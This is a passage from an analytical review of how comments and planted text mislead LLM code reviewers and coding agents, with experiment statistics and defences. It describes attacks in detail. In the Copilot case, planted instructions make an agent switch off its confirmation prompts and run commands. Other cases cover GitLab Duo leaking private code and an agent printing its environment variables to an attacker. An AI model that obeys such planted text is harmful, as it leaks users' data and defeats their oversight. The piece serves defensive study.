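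| Model | Found without comments | Found with adversarial comments | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
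| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

Thornton reports that the share of missed flaws changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points. None of the differences is statistically significant.

### What a sample of 100 can show

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which compares two conditions on the same samples. The test ignores every program with the same result in both conditions. Let b be the number of flaws lost and c the number gained. If the comments make no difference, each changed result is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. When b and c differ, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

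p = 2 · Σₖ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

where k runs from 0 to the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

Suppose a comment makes a model lose 8 detections and gain 3 in 100 programs, so its detection rate drops by 5 points. With 11 changed results, p is 2 · (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2,048, or about 0.23, so the drop isn't statistically significant. Even if losses really were that much more common than gains, another test with 11 changed results would reach significance only about 15 percent of the time. The test could therefore easily miss a real effect of 5 points.

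Thornton treats 5 points as the smallest drop that matters in practice and argues that the experiment was large enough to detect a drop close to that size. The calculation assumes that comments cause only losses. That is roughly what happened with Claude Opus 4.6, but Llama 3.3 had 23 changed results, with 12 losses and 11 gains. With that many changes, at least 17 would have to be losses for the result to be statistically significant, which is a drop of 11 points.

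Across all eight models, the adversarial comments led to 48 losses and 53 gains in detection over 773 comparisons. A general drop of 5 percentage points would have produced about 39 more losses than gains. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the models reviewed the same programs, but they make a general drop of that size unlikely. A moderate effect on a single model remains possible.

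The individual losses are hard to interpret. In one Java program with a flaw in its access rules, three commercial models missed the flaw when the adversarial comment was present. The comment may well have caused this, but Thornton ran each combination only once, at a setting that allows some randomness, so some results might have changed if the models had reviewed the same file again.

### Easy flaws and generous scoring

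The programs were fairly easy to review because each was a single short file and static analysis tools could find every flaw. The commercial models found about nine in ten without help, and even truthful warnings about the vulnerability raised their detection rates by no more than 3 points. Comments may have more influence when a flaw is harder to see. *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, which tested cues outside the code, found that flaws requiring reasoning about the program's meaning were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as flaws with a recognizable surface pattern. But the open models in Thornton's experiment missed many flaws and still showed no overall drop in detection.

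The misleading descriptions may have had a small effect. All five commercial models found fewer flaws with them than without comments, by 1 to 4 points. This is weak evidence, because five independent models would all move in the same direction about one time in sixteen if the descriptions had no effect. Thornton doesn't report a separate significance test for this effect.

The scoring may also hide some of the harm. A response counted as a detection if it contained at least one keyword for the flaw. An adversarial comment often names the flaw it denies, so a model that repeated the denial could get credit for finding the flaw. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same keywords apply with and without comments. That is true of errors caused by unusual phrasing, but not of repeated denials, because a file without comments contains no denial to repeat. In a check of 74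 responses, one of the 14 responses to the elaborate comments repeated the denial. Thornton gives no such rate for the main adversarial comments. The models had to list vulnerabilities in a structured format, which probably made repeated denials rare.

The test included no harmless programs. A model that reported every flaw on the keyword list for every file would have scored 100 percent, so the results don't show whether comments changed the number of false alarms.

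The results for the elaborate comments are even less informative. Thornton tested them on only the first 30 programs, none of which were in Java. Without comments, the commercial models found 98.0 percent of the flaws in these 30 programs and 90.5 percent in the other 70. Elaborate comments therefore appeared to improve detection when compared with the average for all 100 programs, but Thornton shows that the choice of programs accounts for nearly all of the apparent improvement. With only 30 programs, a model that found no additional flaws with the comments would have to miss six that it had found without them, a drop of 20 percentage points, for the drop to be statistically significant. The conclusion that elaborate comments work no better than simple ones is therefore tentative.

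Thornton also wrote all the comments in advance and didn't adjust them to any model. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports high success rates for adaptive attackers against four vulnerability detectors, so Thornton's null result does not extend to such attackers.

### Notices to AI reviewers in real scripts

Some people already write comments for automated reviewers. Cloudflare uses language models to look for abuse in Workers, small scripts that customers upload to run on its network. In March 2026 its security team found scripts containing text addressed to these models, according to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026). One script, from a wave of tools for disguising internet traffic, contained thousands of lines of repeated notices in several languages. They told AI reviewers that the code was legitimate, followed good practice and did nothing harmful. These notices are mostly false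 safety claims rather than planted instructions.

The discovery shows that the tactic exists outside laboratories, but not how common it is or whether it worked. To measure its effect, the team took 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or other private information, and most of the others redirected internet traffic. The team inserted between 1 and 1,000 notices at random points in each script and asked seven models whether the script was malicious. The test used 23 variants of each script and 18,400 calls to the models.

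Those numbers are not quite consistent. Seven models reviewing 23 variants of 100 scripts would need 16,100 calls, and Cloudflare counts 789 valid answers for the unaltered scripts, but seven models could give at most 700. Eight models, or a repeated run of one model, would explain both figures, but the report mentions neither.

A small number of notices affected models very differently. With 20 notices in each script, one of the cheaper models detected 67 percent of the scripts, down from 90 percent, while another improved from 65 to 75 percent. The three most capable models stayed the same or improved by up to 5 percentage points. The average across the seven models fell only from 68.0 to 67.4 percent.

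With 1,000 notices, the average rose to 74.6 percent. Five models became more likely to call the scripts malicious, which makes sense because honest programmers have little reason to fill a file with assurances to an automated reviewer. The language of the notices also affected some models' results. One cheaper model detected 68 percent of the scripts with 1,000 English notices and 82 percent with 1,000 Russian ones.

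The experiment included no harmless scripts, so it can't show whether detection rose because the models recognized malicious code more accurately or because they became more likely to flag any script. If the latter, they could wrongly flag the code of an honest developer who writes an overeager note to AI reviewers.

When given very large numbers of notices, two of the three most capable models sometimes refused to answer or returned garbled text instead of a verdict. If the program around the model lets a script through whenever it gets no clear verdict, an attacker can benefit without persuading the model.

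### File size and the 1 percent figure

Cloudflare also grouped the results by the share of each file taken up by comments. Models detected 67.3 percent of the scripts without added notices, but only 53.3 percent when comments made up less than 1 percent of the file. Cloudflare calls this range the "bypass zone" and explains that a few subtle assurances can influence a model without arousing suspicion. The news site Techzine wrote that detection "nearly halves" in this range, but it falls by only about a fifth.

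This comparison mixes the effect of the comments with the effect of file size. For example, 20 notices totaling 10,000 characters would make up about 9 percent of a file that started with 100,000 characters, but only 0.3 percent of one that started with 3 million. The group with less than 1 percent comments therefore has disproportionately many large files, and the models missed most of the malicious code in large files even without added notices.

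The results within each size band show how much the notices themselves changed.

| File size | Scripts | Detected without notices | With 1 notice | With 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

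Detection does not drop by 14 points in any of the bands. Weighted by the number of scripts, the average detection rate is 66.8 percent without notices, 65.1 percent with one and 66.9 percent with 20. The published figures for comment share lead to the same conclusion. Across all the groups with English notices, the models detected 66.1 percent of the scripts, about 1 point less than without notices.

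File size alone could explain the 53.3 percent detection rate in the "bypass zone". Without notices, the models detected about 91 percent of the scripts up to 3 MB and 17.6 percent of the larger ones. If half the answers in the zone came from the larger scripts, the rate would be about 54 percent even if the notices had no effect. Large scripts were a third of the whole collection, so a half is plausible in a group weighted towards large files. File size could also explain the 98 to 99 percent detection rate where comments made up more than a quarter of the file. Most of those files must have been small, and the models detected nearly all small malicious scripts anyway.

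A smaller effect may remain in the largest files, where detection fell from 17.6 to 12.3 percent with 20 notices. Over 33 scripts and seven models, this is a difference of only about 12 detections. Cloudflare doesn't report how many individual verdicts changed in each direction, so McNemar's test can't be applied to these files. They were also too large for any of the models to take in at once, so the team had to shorten them, which may have removed the malicious part in some cases.

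The drop from 90 to 67 percent in one cheaper model is much harder to attribute to chance. Without the notices, that model missed only 10 scripts, so it could gain at most 10 detections with them. If it gave a valid answer for every script, its net loss of 23 means it lost at most 33, and even a split of 33 to 10 gives a p-value below 0.001. The notices probably misled this model, but Cloudflare doesn't name the models, so a team can't tell whether it uses the affected one.

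### False assurances that models accept

In a more tightly controlled experiment, reported in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that false claims can substantially affect the search for vulnerabilities. They gave models real C and C++ functions together with notes that appeared to come from a static analysis tool. The notes were separate from the code, so they weren't comments, but some made the same kind of claim as a false safety comment. For example, a note might state that the program checks a number on line 12 when line 12 contains no such check.

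Liu and Gao compared these false assurances with true notes about the same operations. One DeepSeek model found 75 percent of 83 vulnerable functions with the true notes and 64 percent with the false ones. Switching to the false notes lost 10 detections and gained 1 (p = 0.012). The invented example above also had 11 changed results, but they split 8 to 3, so its 5-point drop was not significant. Liu and Gao later tested seven newer models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points.

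Results for the same DeepSeek model also show how small samples can hide an effect. On two further sets, of 66 and 141 vulnerable functions, false assurances lowered its detection by 9 and 6 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. When Liu and Gao combined all three sets, the drop was 8 points, with 40 losses and 16 gains (p = 0.002). They chose to combine the sets after seeing the results, which makes this weaker evidence than a planned test, but detection fell in all three sets.

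False alarms had the opposite effect. When the notes falsely claimed that a repaired function lacked a check, the DeepSeek model judged 79 percent of the repaired functions correctly instead of 67 percent. It tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. It disputed the false alarms in 80 percent of its answers, but the false assurances in only 28 percent.

The model could often recognize a false assurance. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it rejected 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. In an ordinary review, an assurance apparently led it to look elsewhere. Confirming that a check is missing can also be harder than finding one that is present, so attention may not fully explain the difference.

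Several things could explain why false assurances mattered here and adversarial comments didn't in Thornton's experiment. A tool's report in the prompt probably seems more reliable than a remark in the file under review. The functions here were also harder. Without notes, the DeepSeek model found only 45 percent of the vulnerable ones, whereas DeepSeek Chat found 89 percent of the flaws in Thornton's programs, though the two may be different versions. Finally, Liu and Gao compared false notes with true ones, which may have helped a little, so the drop might be smaller in a comparison with no notes.

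Information about a change can have a similar influence even if it makes no claim about a particular line. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* varied the supposed author of the code, the wording of the task and the verdict of an earlier analysis, and all eight models it tested changed some of their verdicts. Mostly, the cues made a model more or less likely to call code vulnerable, without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. A demonstration attack that combined forged information about a change with an invented scan report hid up to 97 percent of the vulnerabilities that the models had previously detected. Such an attack could mislead even a reviewer that ignored every comment in the code.

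### Is judging code harder to sway than writing it?

Thornton contrasts the null result with attacks on code-writing models that, by the paper's account, succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases, and concludes that comments influence what models write much more than what they find in finished code. A difference is plausible because only a reviewing model has finished code to check a comment against.

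The figures support this conclusion less than they seem to. The 75 percent comes from the HACKODE attack, described earlier, which used trigger strings found by search on older open models, while Thornton used fixed comments in plain English on mostly newer models. The 100 percent comes from a study by Keuper of hidden instructions in scientific papers that language models had to review. Reviewing a paper is a form of judging, so this result is evidence against the idea that models are generally harder to sway when they judge. Thornton suggests that peer review is easier to influence because it is subjective, whereas a program either contains a vulnerability or doesn't.

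A comment can mislead a model even when the question has a definite answer. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asked six models whether solutions to programming exercises were correct. Each exercise had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the models reasoned step by step before answering. The study then added a short comment at the top of the code declaring it correct.

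| Model, on Python solutions | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no comment | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, with comment | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no comment | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with comment | 82.8% | 65.3% |

The comment made both models more willing to accept both correct and incorrect solutions. An experiment with only correct solutions would have made it look helpful. Claims that an expert had written the code had much less effect, at most 2.3 points for these two models in Python. Comments that described the wrong task had a larger effect, reducing the share of correct Java solutions that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5 to 59.8 percent.

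These models are older than most of the commercial ones Thornton tested, and newer models may be less easily swayed. Checking whether a program solves an exercise also differs from looking for a security flaw, which may have a familiar pattern. But results from Moon and colleagues, and from CodeCrash on predicting a program's output, show that false comments can mislead a model about finished code. Liu and Gao found that false claims can mislead models even when they are looking for vulnerabilities.

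Finished code therefore probably helps a model resist a false comment only if the model checks the comment against the code and the code shows whether the comment is true. It often doesn't when the comment is a false safety claim.

A fair comparison between writing and reviewing code would use the same model, the same flaw and the same false claim for both tasks. For example, a comment could falsely state that another system filters all input to a database query. Researchers would first ask the model to write the query and count how many more unsafe queries it wrote with this comment than with a neutral one. They would then ask it to review finished unsafe queries and count how many more flaws it missed with the false comment. The review would also need to include safe queries, to measure any change in false alarms. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, so the size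 of the difference between the two tasks is still unknown.

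## Comments read by agents that edit files and run commands

A completion model or reviewer misled by a comment produces text that a developer can still reject, but a misled coding agent can edit a file or run a command before the developer sees anything.

### From a comment to a command

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make the discount function reject any discount above 1. An outsider has added a comment to the file, which states that a certain set-up script must run before anyone changes the module. The comment can become an action in five steps:

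1. The model requests the file, since it has to read the function before it can change it.
2. The program around the model opens the file and adds its text, comments included, to the context as tool output.
3. The model forms its next request from everything in the context. If it takes the comment for a rule of the project, it plans to run the script first.
4. The model requests the command, and the surrounding program runs it, either at once or after asking the programmer.
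5. The script's output joins the context, and the model goes on to write the discount check.

The discount check may work correctly, so the finished work might not show that anything else happened. The comment is also hard to judge because many legitimate projects have such scripts. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should ask before following an instruction that could have serious side effects, but the model can't know the side effects here unless it reads and understands the script.

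In the notation of the threat model, the agent draws its k-th request, aₖ, from

aₖ ∼ π(· | D ∪ Uₖ)

and the output of that request, oₖ, joins the untrusted text:

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {oₖ}

A comment in a completion prompt affects one suggestion. If an agent opens the file with its third request and makes 50 in all, the comment is in the context for the other 47, unless the surrounding program trims it. If the comment had an independent 1 percent chance of diverting each of those requests, the probability of it diverting at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁷, or 38 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that has passed over a comment once is likely to do so again. More steps also give the model more chances to notice that something is wrong.

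An agent on a developer's laptop often runs under her account, so it may be able to read her login keys, change her other projects or publish code in her name. The program around the model can limit these permissions, a defence discussed later.

The agent's edits can also outlast the session. If it copies the false rule into a README, an agent in the next session will find it there, and Git will attribute it to the programmer. Copying the rule into an AGENTS file is riskier, because agents read that file as standing guidance for the project. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated this kind of persistent injection in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through AGENTS files that could be overwritten. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, OpenAI hardened its repository workflows and documented AGENTS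 files as untrusted input. This is in tension with OpenAI's Model Spec, which expects a model to act in line with those files.

### Private code leaked through GitLab Duo

GitLab Duo is the assistant built into GitLab, a service where teams store and review code. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published by the security company Legit Security in May 2025, describes how text in a public project could make Duo leak code from a private one. Duo responded to instructions that the researchers planted in source code, in commit messages (the notes that accompany saved changes), and in the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests).

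For the code theft, they hid the text in the source code of a merge request to a public project. A user then asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo could see everything the user could, and its answer included code changes from a private project, in a form that made the user's browser send them to an outside server. The attack worked without Duo running a command on anyone's machine, because Duo had the user's permissions and a way to send data out.

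The planted text was in a source file. Legit Security calls it "a hidden comment" in its summary, but GitLab users also write comments on merge requests, so it may not have been a code comment. Legit Security also showed that planted text could make Duo recommend a malicious package or describe a malicious merge request as safe. It gave no success rates for these attacks.

Legit Security reported the problem on 12 February 2025, and GitLab later confirmed that it had fixed both the prompt injection and the unsafe display of Duo's answers. The patch the researchers describe stops Duo from displaying certain page elements that point to sites outside gitlab.com. This closes the route through which the code leaked, but it wouldn't stop Duo from reading an instruction in a file and acting on it in some other way.

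GitLab's documentation page *Security threats in agentic systems* still lists code comments and file contents among the routes by which malicious instructions reach an agent. GitLab considers injection most dangerous when an agent also has access to sensitive systems and can act without approval. Its warning covers destructive acts, such as deleting issues, as well as the risk Willison described of an agent sending data out.

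### Copilot changes its own settings

In the summer of 2025, Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code could write to files in a project without asking, including the project's settings. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that used this flaw (CVE-2025-53773). When a developer asked Copilot about a file that contained planted instructions, Copilot changed a setting to turn off all requests for confirmation. It then ran a command that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. The attack worked on Windows and macOS.

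The developer had an approval step, but it offered little protection because the agent could remove it by editing the rule that required approval.

In this case the text was in a source file, very probably as a comment. The blogger notes that people might soon discover instructions embedded as comments, then presents a version written in invisible characters. That version worked several times but was much less reliable, and models often refused it. The blogger chose a source file because it was the easiest place to test, and expected the same result from a web page, an issue or a tool's response. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that text in a source file can lead an agent to run a command, but not that source files work better than other places.

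The blogger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft, which said it was already tracking the issue, fixed it in its August security update. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on 13 August, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record. The GCVE database's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. The demonstration used Visual Studio Code, which is a separate product.

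The first fix may have been incomplete. In a November 2025 social media post, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a researcher claimed to have bypassed it and pointed to another Microsoft patch, CVE-2025-64660.

Embrace The Red also warned that an attacker who could run commands this way could write the same instructions into a developer's other projects. The instructions would then spread like a computer virus through colleagues who downloaded those projects. The blogger didn't report a case of this happening.

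### A README that recommends a malicious program

In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, demonstrated an attack on agents that people use to look for security flaws. The institute's *Exploit Brief* explains that they added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map, and asked an agent to perform security testing on the copy. The agent ran the program.

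The attack worked on Codex with GPT-5.5 and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Both agents were in a mode where a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and risky) approves most commands and a person approves the rest.

The text that steered the agents was in the README. Decoy files supported it by making the malicious program look like an ordinary security checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* mentions "code comments or documentation" as hiding places, but the detailed account of the attack describes no planted source comment.

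The README recommended the checker to the project's contributors, as thousands of legitimate READMEs do, and didn't tell the agent to do anything suspicious. Most of the deception was in the false claim about what the program was, so the agent had to believe that claim as well as follow the recommendation. A filter that looks for commands aimed at AI systems would find little to flag.

The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction for AI agents to delete tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't.

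In some runs of the geopy demonstration, Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 recognized that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained prompt injection, neither found it.

The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but published no success rate. They informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, and they mention no fix from either.

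They conclude that developers can't fix the weakness in the model itself. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that he agreed training wouldn't remove it, but he disputed the wider conclusion that agents are unfit for defensive work. He blamed the practice of giving one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems. The demonstration supports his narrower point at least as well as the wider conclusion, since the malicious program needed all three to do serious damage.

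In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack used pull-request titles, issue bodies and issue comments. Some write-ups, such as Bansal's post of the same title, mistakenly say "source code comments".

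### What developers report

None of the current tests described here measures source comments separately. Their success rates are for planted text in general or for text in another part of a project.

The clearest figure from a model developer on coding comes from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a report published with a new model) for Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, attackers had a success rate of zero over 200 attempts, even without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. A low rate in one setting therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, and a constrained environment may be easier to defend than a developer's laptop.

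The most widely quoted results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, come from a general rather than coding-specific benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
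| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these figures about its own and its competitors' models, so independent confirmation would be valuable. But a tenfold difference between models on one benchmark suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem, even if they can't remove it.

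A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.8. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.0 percent of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵) against Opus 5 and 7.2 percent against Opus 4.8. The measured rates for 15 attempts are lower, even allowing for rounding, probably because a few scenarios are weak and most are strong, so an attacker who fails once in a strong one usually keeps failing. A defender would want to know which scenarios are weak, and the average doesn't show that.

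Anthropic's *System Card* (22 September 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### What independent tests find

Independent tests on coding agents have produced much higher rates. *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) placed malicious text in projects and varied how the user phrased the request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with the baseline phrasing.

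| Agent and model | Preparing the environment, text in a configuration file | Running the tests, text in a test file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.4 followed the text in the test file about four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, another coding agent. The program around the model evidently matters a lot, so a rate for a model alone may not predict how a product behaves. The task matters too, since the four rates were between 2.6 and 17.5 percent for another task with the text in a test file.

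The effect of the user's phrasing is less certain. Codex with GPT-5.4 prepared the environment as the attacker wanted in 17.5 percent of runs after a terse request and in 37.5 percent after a vague one with typos. These percentages imply only about 40 runs each, so the gap could partly be chance. Phrasing also seemed to affect how often Claude Code warned the user, which it did in 38.9 percent of runs with the baseline request for this task and in about 14 percent with each of the other three phrasings.

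A test file is source code, so these results are more relevant to comments than most. But they don't isolate the effect of comments, because a test file also contains names, strings and commands. The task also differed between the two files, so comparing the two columns doesn't show whether a test file is a better place to hide an injection than a configuration file.

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) list malicious code comments among the ways to inject prompts into the coding agents Claude Code and Cline. Based on earlier reports, they rate the risk as low to medium for Claude Code and high for Cline. Their own experiments tested poisoned tool descriptions rather than comments.

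A simple experiment would put the same text in a comment, a README and a test's error message, and give each version to the same agent with the same task. The effects might differ little, as they did for ordinary models between comments and print commands in CodeCrash. But an agent may treat a README as guidance for the whole project and a comment as a remark about one function.

### Attackers who adapt and retry

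Tests that use a fixed attack overstate how well a defence works. *Trojan Horse* (October 2026) introduced TrojanForge, a program that plants text in a repository and tries again if the agent doesn't act on it, and tested it on four commercial coding agents. When the aim was to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program, TrojanForge succeeded in more than 90 percent of cases in every setting and took about five trials per repository. Attempts to steal data or destroy files took about eight. Across all four aims, attacks succeeded most often against Deepseek (75 percent) and OpenClaw (74 percent).

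A simpler method, which wrote its text once and put it in a random place, succeeded in only 2.9 percent of attempts to steal data and never destroyed anything. TrojanForge also chooses where to put its text more carefully, so retrying accounts for only part of the difference. An attacker seldom gets eight tries on a victim's machine, but anyone can download a public project, run the same agent on it, and test the attack there first.

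Experiments outside coding support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at three universities trained small models to check whether each action served the user's request. After the training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5 percent of the time on a standard set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks worked on them before the training, so comparing the two rates overstates how much rewriting helps.

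A specialist can also concentrate on one weakness. In August 2026 an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode worked 80 percent of the time, according to SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Willison. The attack used a file archive, not a comment. The summary doesn't give the number of attempts, so the figure needs caution. It doesn't contradict the 2.0 percent on Gray Swan's benchmark, because a benchmark averages over many scenarios, whereas a researcher refines one attack until it works and then reports how often it succeeds.

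The text that strangers leave for agents in practice seems to be cruder. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) collected text addressed to AI systems on GitHub and replayed it to current models, without rewriting attacks that failed. The text was in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display, in places such as issues rather than in source file comments. Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had 43 runs each and never complied with the attacks. Haiku finished the legitimate task and pointed out the injection in 12 runs, and Sonnet did so in 24.

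Opus returned no answer in 22 runs, and Sonnet in 16. This kept the attacker from taking control but left the user's task undone, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a project's agent from working.

A weaker model did follow some of the attacks. In one run it contacted the attacker's address and printed its environment variables, settings that can include passwords and keys. In four others it labeled an issue as the attacker wanted. The researchers point out that projects naturally choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue, and those agents read text that anyone can write.

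## Defences and what each one costs

A team can clean a file before the model receives it, change how the model treats outside text, or check and restrict what the model produces. Cleaning and training lower the chance that misleading text works, and permission limits reduce the harm when it does.

### Removing comments

A program that deletes every comment before the model receives a file removes all four kinds of misleading text from the comments, but leaves the same text in names and strings. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that removing comments from C and C++ code cut the success rate of attacks through comments to zero, but attacks through names still worked.

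Removal also changed the results on files that nobody had attacked. One model, Llama3.1-8B, found 1,685 vulnerabilities instead of 1,552, an increase of 8.6 percent. That may be an improvement, but it could also mean that the model had become quicker to call code vulnerable.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the report on notices to AI reviewers, calls comment removal "highly effective" but does not test it. Thornton tested it and advises against it. The test compared removal with three alternatives: reviewing each file twice, with and without comments, and counting any flaw found in either review; giving the model a static analysis tool's findings; and warning the model about suspicious comments.

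| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Perplexity Sonar Pro | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | |
| Comments removed | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Two reviews | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
| Static-analysis findings | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |
| Warnings | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |

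Removing comments raised detection rates for two models and lowered them for two. Thornton concludes that weaker models lost helpful context, but the removed comments were adversarial, and DeepSeek's 89 percent detection rate after removal is the same as its rate on programs that never had any. Its higher score with the adversarial comments could be due to chance.

The first row is also a poor baseline for the others. The warnings recovered none of the earlier misses, yet three of the four models scored higher with them, which is impossible if both rows cover the same reviews. Thornton ran 4,646 reviews to test the defences, but testing four defences on 100 programs with four models takes only 1,600. The extra reviews used other kinds of comments, some of which existed only for 30 easier programs, so part of each apparent gain probably comes from those programs. Comparing the defences with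 one another is safer. Removal did no better than warnings for any model and did 3 to 4 points worse for DeepSeek and Perplexity, which gives Thornton's advice some support.

Cloudflare and Thornton can both be right because they are considering different files. Cloudflare screens scripts that strangers upload to determine whether they are malicious. The stranger wrote all the comments in such a script, so removing the comments loses little that a screener should rely on. When a team reviews its own project, most of the comments are honest, and some state what the code is supposed to do. A reviewer may need those comments to notice that an access rule is missing.

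Running two reviews keeps the benefit of honest comments, and no comment can influence the second review. This costs twice as much as one review, and the developer sees the false alarms from both. Thornton didn't measure false alarms for any of these defences.

### Files that an agent has to give back

Removing comments from a file before a coding agent reads it can delete them from the project, because the agent, unlike a reviewing model, also writes the file back. If this happens to the discount function, the comment explaining that 0.2 means 20 percent off is lost. So would be a licence notice, a `noqa` comment, or a `go:build` comment that stops the file from being compiled for the wrong operating system.

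A program that removes comments before the agent reads the code has to clean a copy, keep the original, and transfer only the agent's changes back to it. It can leave a blank line in place of each comment so that the line numbers still match. This works for lines that the agent doesn't touch. But if the agent changes a function to accept 20 instead of 0.2, it can't update a comment it never saw, so the comment becomes misleading even though no attacker was involved. The agent may also print the original file with an ordinary command, so the program has to clean the output of commands too.

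A more selective program would remove only suspicious text. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, describe one that cleans the copy shown to the model and leaves the project alone. It splits the code into comments, strings, names and blocks that never affect the result, and gives each item up to three checks:

1. It looks for known injection phrases, invisible characters and similar oddities.
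2. A small local model calculates how improbable each token is. Trigger strings tend to stand out because they contain unusual sequences.
3. The program neutralizes the item and measures how much the small model's next prediction changes.

With X for the whole context, X⁽ⁿ⁾ for the context with item n neutralized, and q for the small model, the score in the third check is

s(n) = JSD( q(· | X), q(· | X⁽ⁿ⁾) )

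where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. This check can find an ordinary-looking name that steers the model, which the other two would miss. It can also flag an honest comment, because a useful comment changes predictions as well.

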